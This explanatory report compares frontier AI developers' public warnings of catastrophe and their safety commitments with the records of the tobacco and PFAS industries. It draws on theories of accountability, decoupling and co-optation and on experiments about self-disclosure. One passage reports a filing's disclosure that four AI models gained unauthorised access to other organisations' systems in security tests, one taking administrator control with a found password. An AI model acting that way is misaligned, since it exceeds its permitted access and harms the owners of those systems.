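# Holding AI companies to their word when they themselves warn of catastrophe

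## From companies that deny harm to companies that warn of it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their leaders have said publicly that AI could kill very large numbers of people or cause human extinction, and the companies have published promises about how they will prevent that. A watchdog is an outside person or organization that checks a company's conduct and publishes the findings, but has no regulatory powers. Academics, charities and journalists have long done this work on cigarettes, chemicals and other hazardous products, usually against companies that said those products were safe.

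A frontier developer makes an acknowledgment when it says publicly that its own technology could cause catastrophe. In doing so, it concedes that its product may be dangerous, which critics of the tobacco industry spent forty years trying to prove about cigarettes. People disagree about whether such candour strengthens or weakens the case made by AI companies' critics.

### How outsiders worked against denial

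The case against cigarettes came from outside the industry. Five studies published within a nine-month period in 1950 reported that lung cancer in men was associated with smoking. The two largest were by Ernest Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain. Thun, an epidemiologist at the American Cancer Society, argues that, in retrospect, the association they found was strong enough to deserve a much faster response than it got. A statistical link can have other explanations, but experimental evidence followed in 1953, when Wynder, Graham and colleagues painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice and produced cancer in 44% of them, according to the Cancer Research Institute's *Smoke Screens*.

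The companies replied on 4 January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers with an estimated audience of 43 million. Fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations sponsored the advertisement, which survives in the industry's archived papers as *TIRC Announced*. The sponsors conceded that doctors of professional standing had run the mouse experiments, but called the results inconclusive and wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. They also wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health." They pledged to treat people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration" in their business and to cooperate closely with those who safeguard it. They also promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a new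 committee, led by a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity". According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public-relations man John W. Hill had persuaded the chief executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it.

Over the next decades outsiders could show that smoking kills, but not what the companies themselves believed. They therefore could not prove that a firm was deceiving its customers by denying evidence it accepted, rather than honestly thinking the evidence weak, which would make it mistaken and perhaps negligent. Proof of deception came by post in May 1994, when Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, opened a box holding 4,000 pages from the files of Brown & Williamson, the third-largest American cigarette maker. PBS reports that the sender's name was given as "Mr.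 Butts", after a cartoon character who talks children into smoking.

The first analysis, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), concluded that Brown & Williamson and British American Tobacco had recognised more than thirty years earlier that nicotine is addictive and that smoke causes cancer. The paper based this partly on the companies' behaviour. Their lawyers had steered scientists away from certain lines of research. If the companies had really doubted that smoking caused disease, they would have had no reason to fear what new studies might find.

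Legal settlements in 1998 and a federal racketeering judgment required the companies to publish far more internal documents from smoking litigation, as *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* explains, although they still withhold some as privileged. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million documents. In the racketeering case, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for over fifty years. She ordered them to advertise the truth about addiction, "low-tar" cigarettes and second-hand smoke, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Philip Morris said it would appeal.

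While tobacco companies disputed findings already published in medical journals, DuPont and 3M, the main American makers of PFAS (the persistent "forever chemicals" found in non-stick pans and treated fabrics), kept much of what they found out of the journals. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examines 39 documents that the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained through litigation. By 1970 DuPont's laboratory had found C8, a chemical used in making Teflon, "highly toxic when inhaled". A company survey of pregnancies among exposed workers found birth defects in two of eight babies, and in 1981 DuPont told its staff that it knew of no evidence of birth defects caused by C8 at the company. It is less certain how long the companies knew of the dangers before the public did, because the paper gives "forty years" in its summary and "at least 21 years" in its results. The documents are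 also a small sample from one lawyer's cases, but they are enough to establish what these two firms knew and did not tell, and outsiders would not have had them without the lawsuits.

### What AI developers say about their own technology

In February 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other dangers, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill every human being. That June, in an interview at an Airbnb conference, he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) repeats this joke from a Business Insider report, along with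 a suggestion that critics quote far less often, that the American president commit perhaps $100 billion to research on AI safety.

A one-sentence joint statement issued on 30 May 2023 put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman signed it, as Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*. So did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

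Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes several other statements. The group, the consumer organisation Public Citizen and two others brought the suit in November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs chose the quotations to win a case, and the quotations vary considerably in strength. Elon Musk of SpaceX compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014 and spoke of "civilization destruction" in 2023. According to the plaintiffs' summary of a 2025 paper, Google DeepMind considers AI at or above human level in most cognitive domains plausible by 2030 and says it could do severe harm, up to harms that "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gives the mildest warning, listing misuse in cyberattacks and biology among "safety concerns" and adding that humanity must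 keep control of superintelligence.

In September 2025, Amodei put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives Amodei's figure as 10% to 25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. These claims differ, since things could go very badly and leave most people alive. The plaintiffs write that the threat behind the 25% includes a large-scale biological attack, but the article they cite for this dates from July 2023, two years before the estimate. A watchdog that holds a company to its leader's words needs to quote them accurately, because otherwise the company will start its reply by correcting the quote.

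The most formal acknowledgment so far is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026. An American company files this document with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. The cover pages state that Anthropic's legal purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages. They took up 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing, Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Nolan quotes the central warning, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan also quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole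 insurance industry, could cover it.

Other passages concern the company's own performance, and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports two of them. Anthropic says that its models' abilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safeguards for them. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests, and that one of them used a password it had found to take administrator control. DuPont, by contrast, kept its equivalent findings in files marked confidential.

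Mills calls the filing unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI and takes the extinction risk seriously, disagrees in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arguing that the filing mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because Mills compares the filing with other companies' share offerings, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. In September 2026, for instance, one Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, as Semafor recounted in *How do you price the end of the world?* Companies also have a selfish reason to list dangers in a share offering, because securities law requires it and an investor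 who has read the warning will find it harder to sue later.

### What they have promised

A commitment is a public statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, in wording that ranges from "must" to "may". In July 2023 seven companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They said they would share what they learned about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and let people inside and outside the company test new models for dangers before release. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies went further, promising to publish their methods for assessing severe risks and to define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below that point, they would not develop or deploy it at all.

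The Seoul promise led AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which are now the main documents for holding them to their word. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one by then. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

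The core of a framework is an if-then rule, which Stelling and colleagues describe as a pair of thresholds. The first is a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of what the model can do. The second is a measurable standard for the safeguards. If the model reaches the first threshold, the company's safeguards have to reach the second. In case they can't, the researchers think a good framework includes a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models until the safeguards are ready.

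The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, required a higher tier of protection for any model that could significantly help a person with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic would have to deploy such a model with safeguards able to withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and protect its weights from theft by most outside attackers. A watchdog can break this rule into questions of fact. Did Anthropic run the tests before release? What were the results, and who decided whether "significantly" applied? Were the safeguards working on the day the model was released? Anthropic has published the rule, but most of the information needed to answer these questions is held inside the company.

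### What is left for the critic to prove

After setting out the companies' warnings, the plaintiffs in the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." No one suing a cigarette maker in 1960 could have opened that way, because the companies denied the harm. Tobacco's critics needed the box of documents from "Mr. Butts" to establish that the companies thought the hazard was real, whereas the leaders of frontier AI developers have said so in signed, dated statements. Critics now have to show that the companies' conduct falls short of their words. Sometimes they allege a breach, meaning that a company departed from a commitment that was still in force. Sometimes they argue that a company that puts the odds of disaster so high should not be behaving as it does, even if it has broken no promise. A breach is easier to prove, because the commitment itself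 is the standard. The second charge needs an argument about what a person who believed the warning would do, and reasonable people disagree about that. Anthropic's founders, for example, told prospective shareholders in a letter quoted by Ortutay that they set up the company largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers"; on that view, building the technology is a way of responding to the danger.

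A company's acknowledgment of a danger does not prove that the danger exists. By 1950 smoking had killed enough people for epidemiologists to count them, but nobody can study human extinction that way. Stelling and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear power became safer step by step by learning from accidents, while some AI harms could be irreversible the first time. Because there is little direct evidence, people quote an executive's estimate as though it were data. It is an opinion, perhaps a well-informed one, so the plaintiffs also appeal to independent experts.

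The contrast with tobacco is also weaker than it looks, because tobacco companies made promises too. The Frank Statement is largely a list of them, and at the racketeering trial the companies' lawyers argued that the pledges had been true when made and that the companies had kept them. In Britain the government relied for decades on voluntary agreements with the industry. Under the first, in 1972, packets carried "health hints" such as advice to leave a long stub. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes an industry that regularly breached these agreements. It cites a 1989 planning document, prepared for a major UK-based tobacco company, as evidence that the companies knew the agreements did not work and promoted them anyway, to avoid binding rules and gain credibility with ministers. After the industry agreed to limit marketing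 to children, researchers measured how much of it children still saw, much as AI watchdogs now check whether AI companies keep their promises. The chemical industry also made promises, through a programme called Responsible Care. AI companies differ from these industries in acknowledging the danger while they make their promises.

AI companies still do not admit everything. The dangers they describe most freely are large, lie in the future, and are often attributed to "AI" in general, so that no one firm has to answer for them. When someone has died and a court may assign blame, the companies defend themselves much as other manufacturers do. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. In its answer to the court, OpenAI denied that the chatbot had caused his death and pointed to misuse of the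 product. In such a case, the family and its experts still have to prove causation against a company that disputes it and holds much of the evidence.

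## Theories of how a company's promises help or disarm its critics

Social scientists who study governments, charities and ordinary businesses have argued since at least the 1970s about whether an organization's promises strengthen its critics. More promises may help critics because a broken promise is easier to prove than a harm. Several of these researchers think promises can also weaken criticism, because they calm people who might have complained.

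### Promises as a hold on those who make them

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink gave the hopeful view its usual name, "accountability politics", in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a book on international campaigns for human rights and the environment. Campaigners take a principle that a powerful actor has publicly endorsed and expose the gap between it and the actor's practice. One of their examples is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which the Soviet Union agreed to clauses on human rights. The following year, dissidents in Moscow set up a group to record violations, and campaigners abroad used its reports against the Soviet government. The dissidents could record the violations because they lived where they happened, whereas critics of frontier AI developers are seldom so close to the conduct they want to check.

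*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* defines accountability as a right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. Both sides must also accept the standards and the judge as legitimate. A published commitment helps with the standards, because a company can hardly call its own rule illegitimate. But it gives the watchdog no authority to judge and no sanction except publicity, which falls short of full accountability.

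Much therefore depends on whether publicity hurts. Schimmelfennig (2001), in *The Community Trap*, explains how it might, using the European Union's decision to admit countries from the former communist bloc. Of the twelve members in the early 1990s, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment to enlargement. Others stood to lose farm subsidies, regional funds or influence, and forecasts of the extra cost under existing policies ranged from 20% to two-thirds of the EU budget. The applicants had little to bargain with. Most of them did 40% to 65% of their trade with the EU, while the whole region accounted for at most about 5% of EU members' external trade. Yet in March 1998 the EU opened the accession process with ten of these countries and started detailed negotiations with five.

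Schimmelfennig argues that the reluctant governments had trapped themselves. The Community's founding treaty allowed "any European state" to apply, and for decades Western leaders had spoken warmly of a united continent. During the Cold War this committed them to nothing in practice, because the countries concerned could not join. When communist rule ended, supporters of enlargement quoted the old declarations, and the reluctant members stopped objecting, because doing so openly would have damaged their standing in the Community. He calls this "rhetorical entrapment" and thinks it silenced the governments without persuading them or changing their interests.

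Like those Cold War speeches, a pause commitment demands little of the company until a model nears the threshold. But entrapment works only if the target has already endorsed the standard and cares what the people around it think. Even then, the target will try to avoid complying by playing down the standard, reinterpreting it, denying that it applies or appealing to a competing value. Schimmelfennig expects these evasions to fail where the standard is clear and consistent. By that reasoning, critics could hold Anthropic less firmly to its old weapons rule, which used the word "significantly", than to a fixed test score.

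It is less certain that companies care enough about their standing. EU governments belong to the same organization and meet constantly, while a frontier developer answers to a looser group of researchers, some of whom joined because of its promises, and customers, investors and officials, many of whom may never have read them. The European evidence is also indirect. Schimmelfennig concedes that he cannot observe the psychological effect of the arguments, and that the main sign of silencing is the absence of open opposition, which could have other causes. The choice of countries fits the theory fairly well, because all five that the EU invited to detailed talks had top ratings for political rights, but the EU left out Lithuania, whose record was as good.

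In the newer debate over admitting Ukraine and its neighbours to the EU, The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse* finds that the rhetorical trap deepens the commitment of people who already favoured enlargement and gives them better arguments, but does not convert sceptics. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), including Schimmelfennig, acknowledge in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* that it is disputed whether the older theories still fit European politics since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If safety frameworks work the same way as the trap in the enlargement debate, they will mostly help employees who already wanted caution. Those employees can point to the text in a meeting, and a colleague in a hurry to release a model has to explain why it does not apply.

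In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), the corporate social responsibility (CSR) researchers Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen argue that a gap between a company's words and its actions is not necessarily bad, because the words can stimulate improvement. *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020), a later paper by Christensen and colleagues, cites a study of Shell, whose idealised talk about sustainable development drew it into dialogue with its critics and eventually led it to change some of its practices. One executive told the researcher Lisa Koep that public statements serve as a "commitment device", according to a summary by Emerald Publishing. Koep interviewed CSR professionals, though, who have reason to think that what they say matters.

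*Talk-action Dynamics* (2021) argues that aspirational talk changes practice only if people inside and outside the company take it seriously and demand action, a condition that critics of this view sometimes miss. The paper draws on the philosopher John Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something and the effect it has on those who hear it. Someone with the authority to make a promise does so by saying it, but its effects depend on how others respond, which the speaker cannot control. On this account, watchdogs help turn promises into practice, and if nobody presses the company, action need not follow. Hershey, Mars and Nestlé all declared their support for ending child slavery in cocoa farming, but child labour continued to supply cheap cocoa from West Africa.

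If talk may turn into action at some unspecified time, no amount of inaction can refute the theory, which weakens it as a defense of a company. Without an agreed date, an outsider cannot tell slow improvement from an excuse. Christensen and colleagues discuss "deferment", in which a company says it has not yet reached its goal but is working on it, and they want companies and critics to negotiate reasonable time frames openly.

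### Promises that quiet the critics

The pessimistic tradition starts from organisations whose results are hard to judge. *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) contrasts schools, research units and government offices, whose methods are also uncertain, with producers whose output customers can inspect. Organisations of the first kind survive largely by having the departments, procedures and professional staff that society expects of them. The expected procedures often fit the daily work badly, and close monitoring would only document the mismatch, so the organisation allows a gap between what it formally declares and what it does. This gap is called decoupling.

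Meyer and Rowan describe how the gap lasts. Managers delegate the real work to professionals. Goals become vague, and information about results becomes scarce: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Inspection becomes a ceremony. Accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies cooperate because they find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to keep checking. None of this requires bad faith. Meyer and Rowan think displays of confidence may even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts when the official rules do not suit the job.

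Meyer and Rowan's description fits safety work at a frontier developer well, since nobody can yet measure reliably how much a given safeguard lowers the chance of catastrophe. They also expected that an organisation would undermine its own legitimacy by admitting that its formal structure did not match its work. That fits less well, because Anthropic made such an admission about its safeguards in a document meant to sell shares. Perhaps an admission does little damage when every competitor is building the same technology.

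Knowing that a company's practice departs from its policy is not enough to tell why. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. It found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice, which is known as decoupling, in different ways and for different reasons. Where a firm did not coordinate its response centrally, the gap could be deliberate or could emerge from what local managers did. The same may be true of frontier AI developers. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that when these developers change their safety frameworks, they leave changes that weaken them unannounced more often than changes that strengthen them. This pattern fits decoupling, but Zhu declines to infer intent from it.

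Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, goes further than Meyer and Rowan. In his view, organisations that face conflicting demands satisfy some people with talk and others with action, which he calls organised hypocrisy and regards as normal. Talk in one direction compensates for action in the other, so a statement of concern makes the matching action less likely. Christensen and colleagues summarise one of his examples, in which a company sets up a council for gender equality, everyone feels reassured that someone is dealing with the issue, and the company can postpone acting. Similarly, an AI company's warning about extinction would satisfy people who want caution, while its next training run satisfies investors.

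Christensen and colleagues agree that some companies talk to avoid acting, but they object that Brunsson treats this possibility as a law and plays down cases in which talk later drives action. Both sides have examples, and choosing between them would require a count of many promises over many years.

A company may keep all its promises and still achieve little. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish the familiar gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, where people follow the policy faithfully but it fails to serve its purpose. They think the second kind has become more common because pressure for transparency pushes organisations to do what their documents describe. It is common where nobody can trace the link between a practice and its result. They say it leads to more complicated internal structures, constant reform,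 and resources diverted from the organisation's main goals.

This ought to worry watchdogs more than ordinary decoupling does, because checking compliance cannot detect it. A developer could run every test in its framework on schedule and still release a dangerous model if the tests measured the wrong thing. A watchdog comparing the developer's conduct with its framework would find no violation. Perpetual reform is easy to find in this industry (Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had gone through nine versions when Zhu collected them), but a company that was honestly learning would also revise its rules often.

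Promises can also change the critics themselves. Co-optation, in its current sense, means drawing critics into a relationship, or adopting their language, in a way that weakens their opposition without meeting their demands. The sociologist Philip Selznick made the idea famous in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in the American South. To protect itself from local opposition, the agency brought the region's agricultural colleges and farm organisations into its work. It gained political support, and its new partners shifted its farm programme towards the interests of better-off farmers. Selznick used the term more broadly, and his case is a useful corrective to the current meaning because the outsiders had real power and changed the agency at least as much as it changed them.

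William Gamson offered a way to tell whether a promise has helped critics or disarmed them. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he examined 53 American protest groups and asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for its cause, and whether the people it spoke for gained anything new. A group that won both had succeeded, and one that won neither had collapsed. Gamson called gains without acceptance pre-emption, and acceptance without gains co-optation.

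Gamson's distinction between acceptance and gains is useful here because frontier developers readily grant their critics acceptance. When the heads of the leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, they endorsed a warning that critics of those companies had been making for years, which counts as acceptance in Gamson's terms. Whether the critics also gained anything depends on what the companies did differently afterwards. Similarly, an invitation to advise on a safety framework counts as a gain only once the framework changes what the company does.

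People in the field use the word "safetywashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for presenting an activity as a contribution to safety when it contributes little. Adam Scholl brought the term into use in a 2022 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many early discussions of AI risk took place. Scholl compared the practice to the oil company Chevron's advertising of a small butterfly reserve that it maintained. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for general improvements in a model's abilities that developers pass off as progress on safety. Some critics extend the charge to AI companies' warnings of catastrophe, which they regard as marketing.

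These theories make different predictions, and a watchdog with good enough records could tell some of them apart. If a developer promises to complete certain safety tests before every release, an outsider could track the share it completes. If Christensen and colleagues are right, that share should rise over the years, and faster where critics press hard. Meyer and Rowan would expect the share to have little to do with the wording of the promise, and would expect the company to resist the outsider's questions. Brunsson would expect the share to stall or fall as the company talks more. Under means–ends decoupling, the company could complete every test without making dangerous releases any rarer. Schimmelfennig's theory is harder to check this way because it is mainly about what opponents of testing no longer feel able to say openly.

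### What it costs to keep, break or rewrite a promise

All of these theories allow for a company that weighs its own interests. A company that finds a commitment inconvenient can keep it, breach it, or revise its text. A revision is silent if the company does not identify it in its own account of the changes. The example below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real company.

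Suppose a company loses 10 units of value, in delay and staff time, by keeping a promise. If it breaks the promise, it loses 40 in reputation, but only if outsiders detect the breach. If it rewrites the promise, it loses 20, again only if outsiders notice. With a 20% chance of detection, the average loss from a breach is 8 (0.2 × 40). With a 45% chance that outsiders notice a rewrite, the average loss from rewriting is 9 (0.45 × 20).

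| Chance of detecting a breach | Chance of noticing a rewrite | Cost of keeping | Cost of breach | Cost of rewriting | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45% | 10 | 8 | 9 | Breach |
| 50% | 45% | 10 | 20 | 9 | Rewrite |
| 50% | 90% | 10 | 20 | 18 | Keep |

If outsiders only get better at detecting breaches, this company switches from breaking its promise to rewriting it. Breaches fall, but critics gain nothing, because the company still does not do what it first said it would. Keeping the promise becomes the company's best option only when outsiders catch more than a quarter of breaches and notice more than half of rewrites. So a watchdog has to compare each version of a framework with the previous one, as well as with the company's conduct while that version is in force.

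The result also depends on how much the company loses by keeping its promise. If that loss rises from 10 to 30 because a pause would now hand the market to a competitor, the company does better to rewrite the promise, even if outsiders notice 90% of the time, because the expected penalty is only 18. Close scrutiny won't make the company keep its promise unless the penalty rises with the loss. Anthropic gave competition as a reason when it withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026.

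If-then commitments give a company another way to avoid keeping its promise, which the table omits, because the company usually decides for itself whether the "if" has come true. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, but he does not believe the company made unreasonable judgements as a result (Gallagher, 2026, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*).

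### Why policing promises can reward silence

The analysis so far starts after the company has made its promise. Before that, the company has to decide whether to promise anything, weighing the cost against what it expects to gain in trust, recruits or goodwill from officials. Under the strictest scrutiny in the table, the lowest possible cost is 10, so a company that expects less than 10 in benefit will promise nothing. It then faces no penalty, because there is no text for anyone to hold against it.

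Criticism aimed only at broken promises falls hardest on the companies that promise most. Gallagher works with the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks when AI companies change or violate their policies, and the article describes lapses by OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, all of which had published safety frameworks. A developer that had published none could not have appeared on such a list, however recklessly it behaved. Readers who judge danger by the number of recorded breaches will rank the companies in the wrong order, and a company's lawyers will notice that vague wording is safer than precise wording.

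How much this matters depends on which theory is right. In the example, a company that expects a benefit of 9 makes a promise and breaks it when scrutiny is lax, but promises nothing when scrutiny is strict. It behaves equally badly in both cases. Someone who agrees with Brunsson will be glad the empty promise is gone, because it reassured people without reason. For Christensen and colleagues, it is a loss, because after some years of pressure the company might have come to do what it promised.

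Uncertainty makes the loss worse. Suppose a company expects a benefit of 12 from making a promise, and keeping it is equally likely to cost 10 or 30. Under strict scrutiny, the company would keep the promise if that cost 10, and rewrite it, at a cost of 18, if keeping it would cost 30. The average cost is 14, which exceeds the benefit, so the company makes no promise, although half the time it would have kept its word. If critics treated an open and well-explained revision more leniently, so that rewriting cost 6 instead of 18, the average would fall to 8 and the company would promise. This is an argument for judging an announced revision less harshly than a silent one, but it works only if critics can tell real hardship from a convenient excuse.

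Critics can also penalize silence. Suppose a company would gain 6 from a promise that costs 10 to keep, but would lose 5 in bad ratings or lost contracts if it said nothing. It will now promise, because a net loss of 4 is better than a loss of 5. But it would do better still with a vague promise that costs 1 to keep and earns the same 6. To prevent that, raters have to score the content of each promise, which requires their own view of what a careful developer ought to do. Stelling and colleagues' assessment did this by scoring frameworks against 65 criteria, so that a missing commitment counts against a company, although it covered only companies that had published a framework.

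Gallagher prefers common minimum standards, and argues that Anthropic's policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone", while its competitors could carry on. Under a shared minimum, a company faces the same expected penalty for skipping a test whether or not it promised to run it. If that penalty is 20 and the test costs 10, running the test is cheaper, and the company cannot avoid the penalty by making no promise or rewriting an old one. SB 53 does only part of this. It makes frameworks compulsory but leaves most of their content to the developers, so a company can still comply by promising little.

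Gallagher's model is financial auditing, where a nonprofit board of experts writes the accounting rules for American companies and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed that, for AI, the government set the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. Gallagher also cites an opposing view from Dean Ball, who thinks that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead. Bromley and Powell's work gives some support to that objection, since a common standard that measured the wrong thing would spread the same mistake to every company. Gallagher agrees that policymakers should not write the technical rules, but does not want to leave that job to the companies that must follow them.

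Until such a standard exists, critics can still judge a company that has promised nothing by what its leaders have said about the danger. Elon Musk's remarks about "civilization destruction" are on record whatever xAI's framework contains. An acknowledgment of danger is less precise than a commitment because it sets no test or deadline, but a company cannot erase it by revising its framework.

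## Experiments on how people react to admissions, warnings and hypocrisy

Whether candour disarms a company's critics depends partly on how people react to it, which psychologists have tested in experiments since at least the early 1990s. They have compared reactions to people who confess and people exposed by someone else, to advisers who disclose a conflict of interest and advisers who hide it, and to hypocrites and plain liars. Few of the experiments concern AI. Most of the subjects were students or paid online participants judging invented characters, so the results are a better guide to how the general public reacts than to how legislators, journalists or funders do.

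### Confessing before someone else tells

Lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can, a tactic called stealing thunder. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) tested it on mock jurors. In the first study, 257 students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. One version left out damaging evidence about the defendant, in another the prosecutor introduced it, and in the third the defence lawyer mentioned it first and the prosecutor repeated it. Another 148 students heard a negligence case in which the damaging evidence concerned the plaintiff's main witness, who in one version raised it himself. In both trials, the evidence did significantly less damage when the affected side disclosed it first. Statistical analysis suggested that jurors found that side more credible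 and that this affected their verdicts.

In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003), mock jurors reinterpreted evidence as less damaging when the defendant's side revealed it, even if nobody had tried to play it down. This happened whether or not the opposing lawyer also brought up the evidence. But the benefit disappeared once the opposing lawyer told the jurors that the defendant's side had used this tactic on them. This suggests that a watchdog achieves little by repeating a company's admission, and more by explaining what the company stood to gain from making it. *Weathering the crisis* (2016), an experiment on corporate crises, found a similar result. Confessing first helped the organization when readers were not explicitly aware that its message was meant to persuade them.

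Companies do not always gain from disclosing bad news themselves. *Softening the Blow* (2013) found that self-disclosure considerably reduced the harm to firms with a poor reputation, but firms with a good one did no better than if a third party had broken the news. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type*, by Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink, found that self-disclosure helped when a brand had behaved immorally but not when its product was harmful. If both results carry over to AI, self-disclosure would help most when a distrusted developer admits breaking a promise and least when a trusted one admits releasing a dangerous model.

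What a company says alongside a confession also matters. In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) pooled six experiments, including some they had not published, which guards against reporting only the successes. In the main one, 201 Canadian undergraduates learned, either from an oversight committee or from the politician involved, that a politician's team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some versions of the confession added why the politician had come forward or how the team had found the problem. Across the six experiments, these additions made the person who confessed seem more trustworthy and credible, though no more expert, even though they contained no substantial new facts about the offence. A company could therefore gain trust from an incident report that dwells on the company's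 openness and says little about the incident.

The treatment in that main experiment was fairly weak, though. Students rated on a nine-point scale whether the politician had publicly admitted the conduct. Those who had read the plain confession averaged 6.0, and those who had learned of the conduct from the committee averaged 4.3. Many had evidently not paid much attention to who disclosed it.

All of these studies deal with a fault that has already occurred and that somebody else might expose. Anthropic's disclosure to investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems fits that description, so the courtroom results are a reasonable guide to how people will react to such incident reports. They are a poor guide to how people will react to Sam Altman's remarks about the end of the world, because a warning of human extinction concerns something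 that has not happened and that nobody is hiding.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

A company that warns about AI while selling it is in some ways like an adviser with a conflict of interest. The public gets much of its knowledge of the risks from the company, which earns more if people find those risks acceptable. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosing a conflict of interest, the usual remedy, can make the advice worse.

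The full figures appear in Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. In the experiment, 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University acted as estimators or advisers. Estimators saw a jar of coins from about three feet away for ten seconds and guessed its value, earning more for closer guesses. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion for an estimator. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these the estimator saw a note disclosing this incentive in large bold type under the suggestion.

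| Average per jar | Shared interests | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion, above the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

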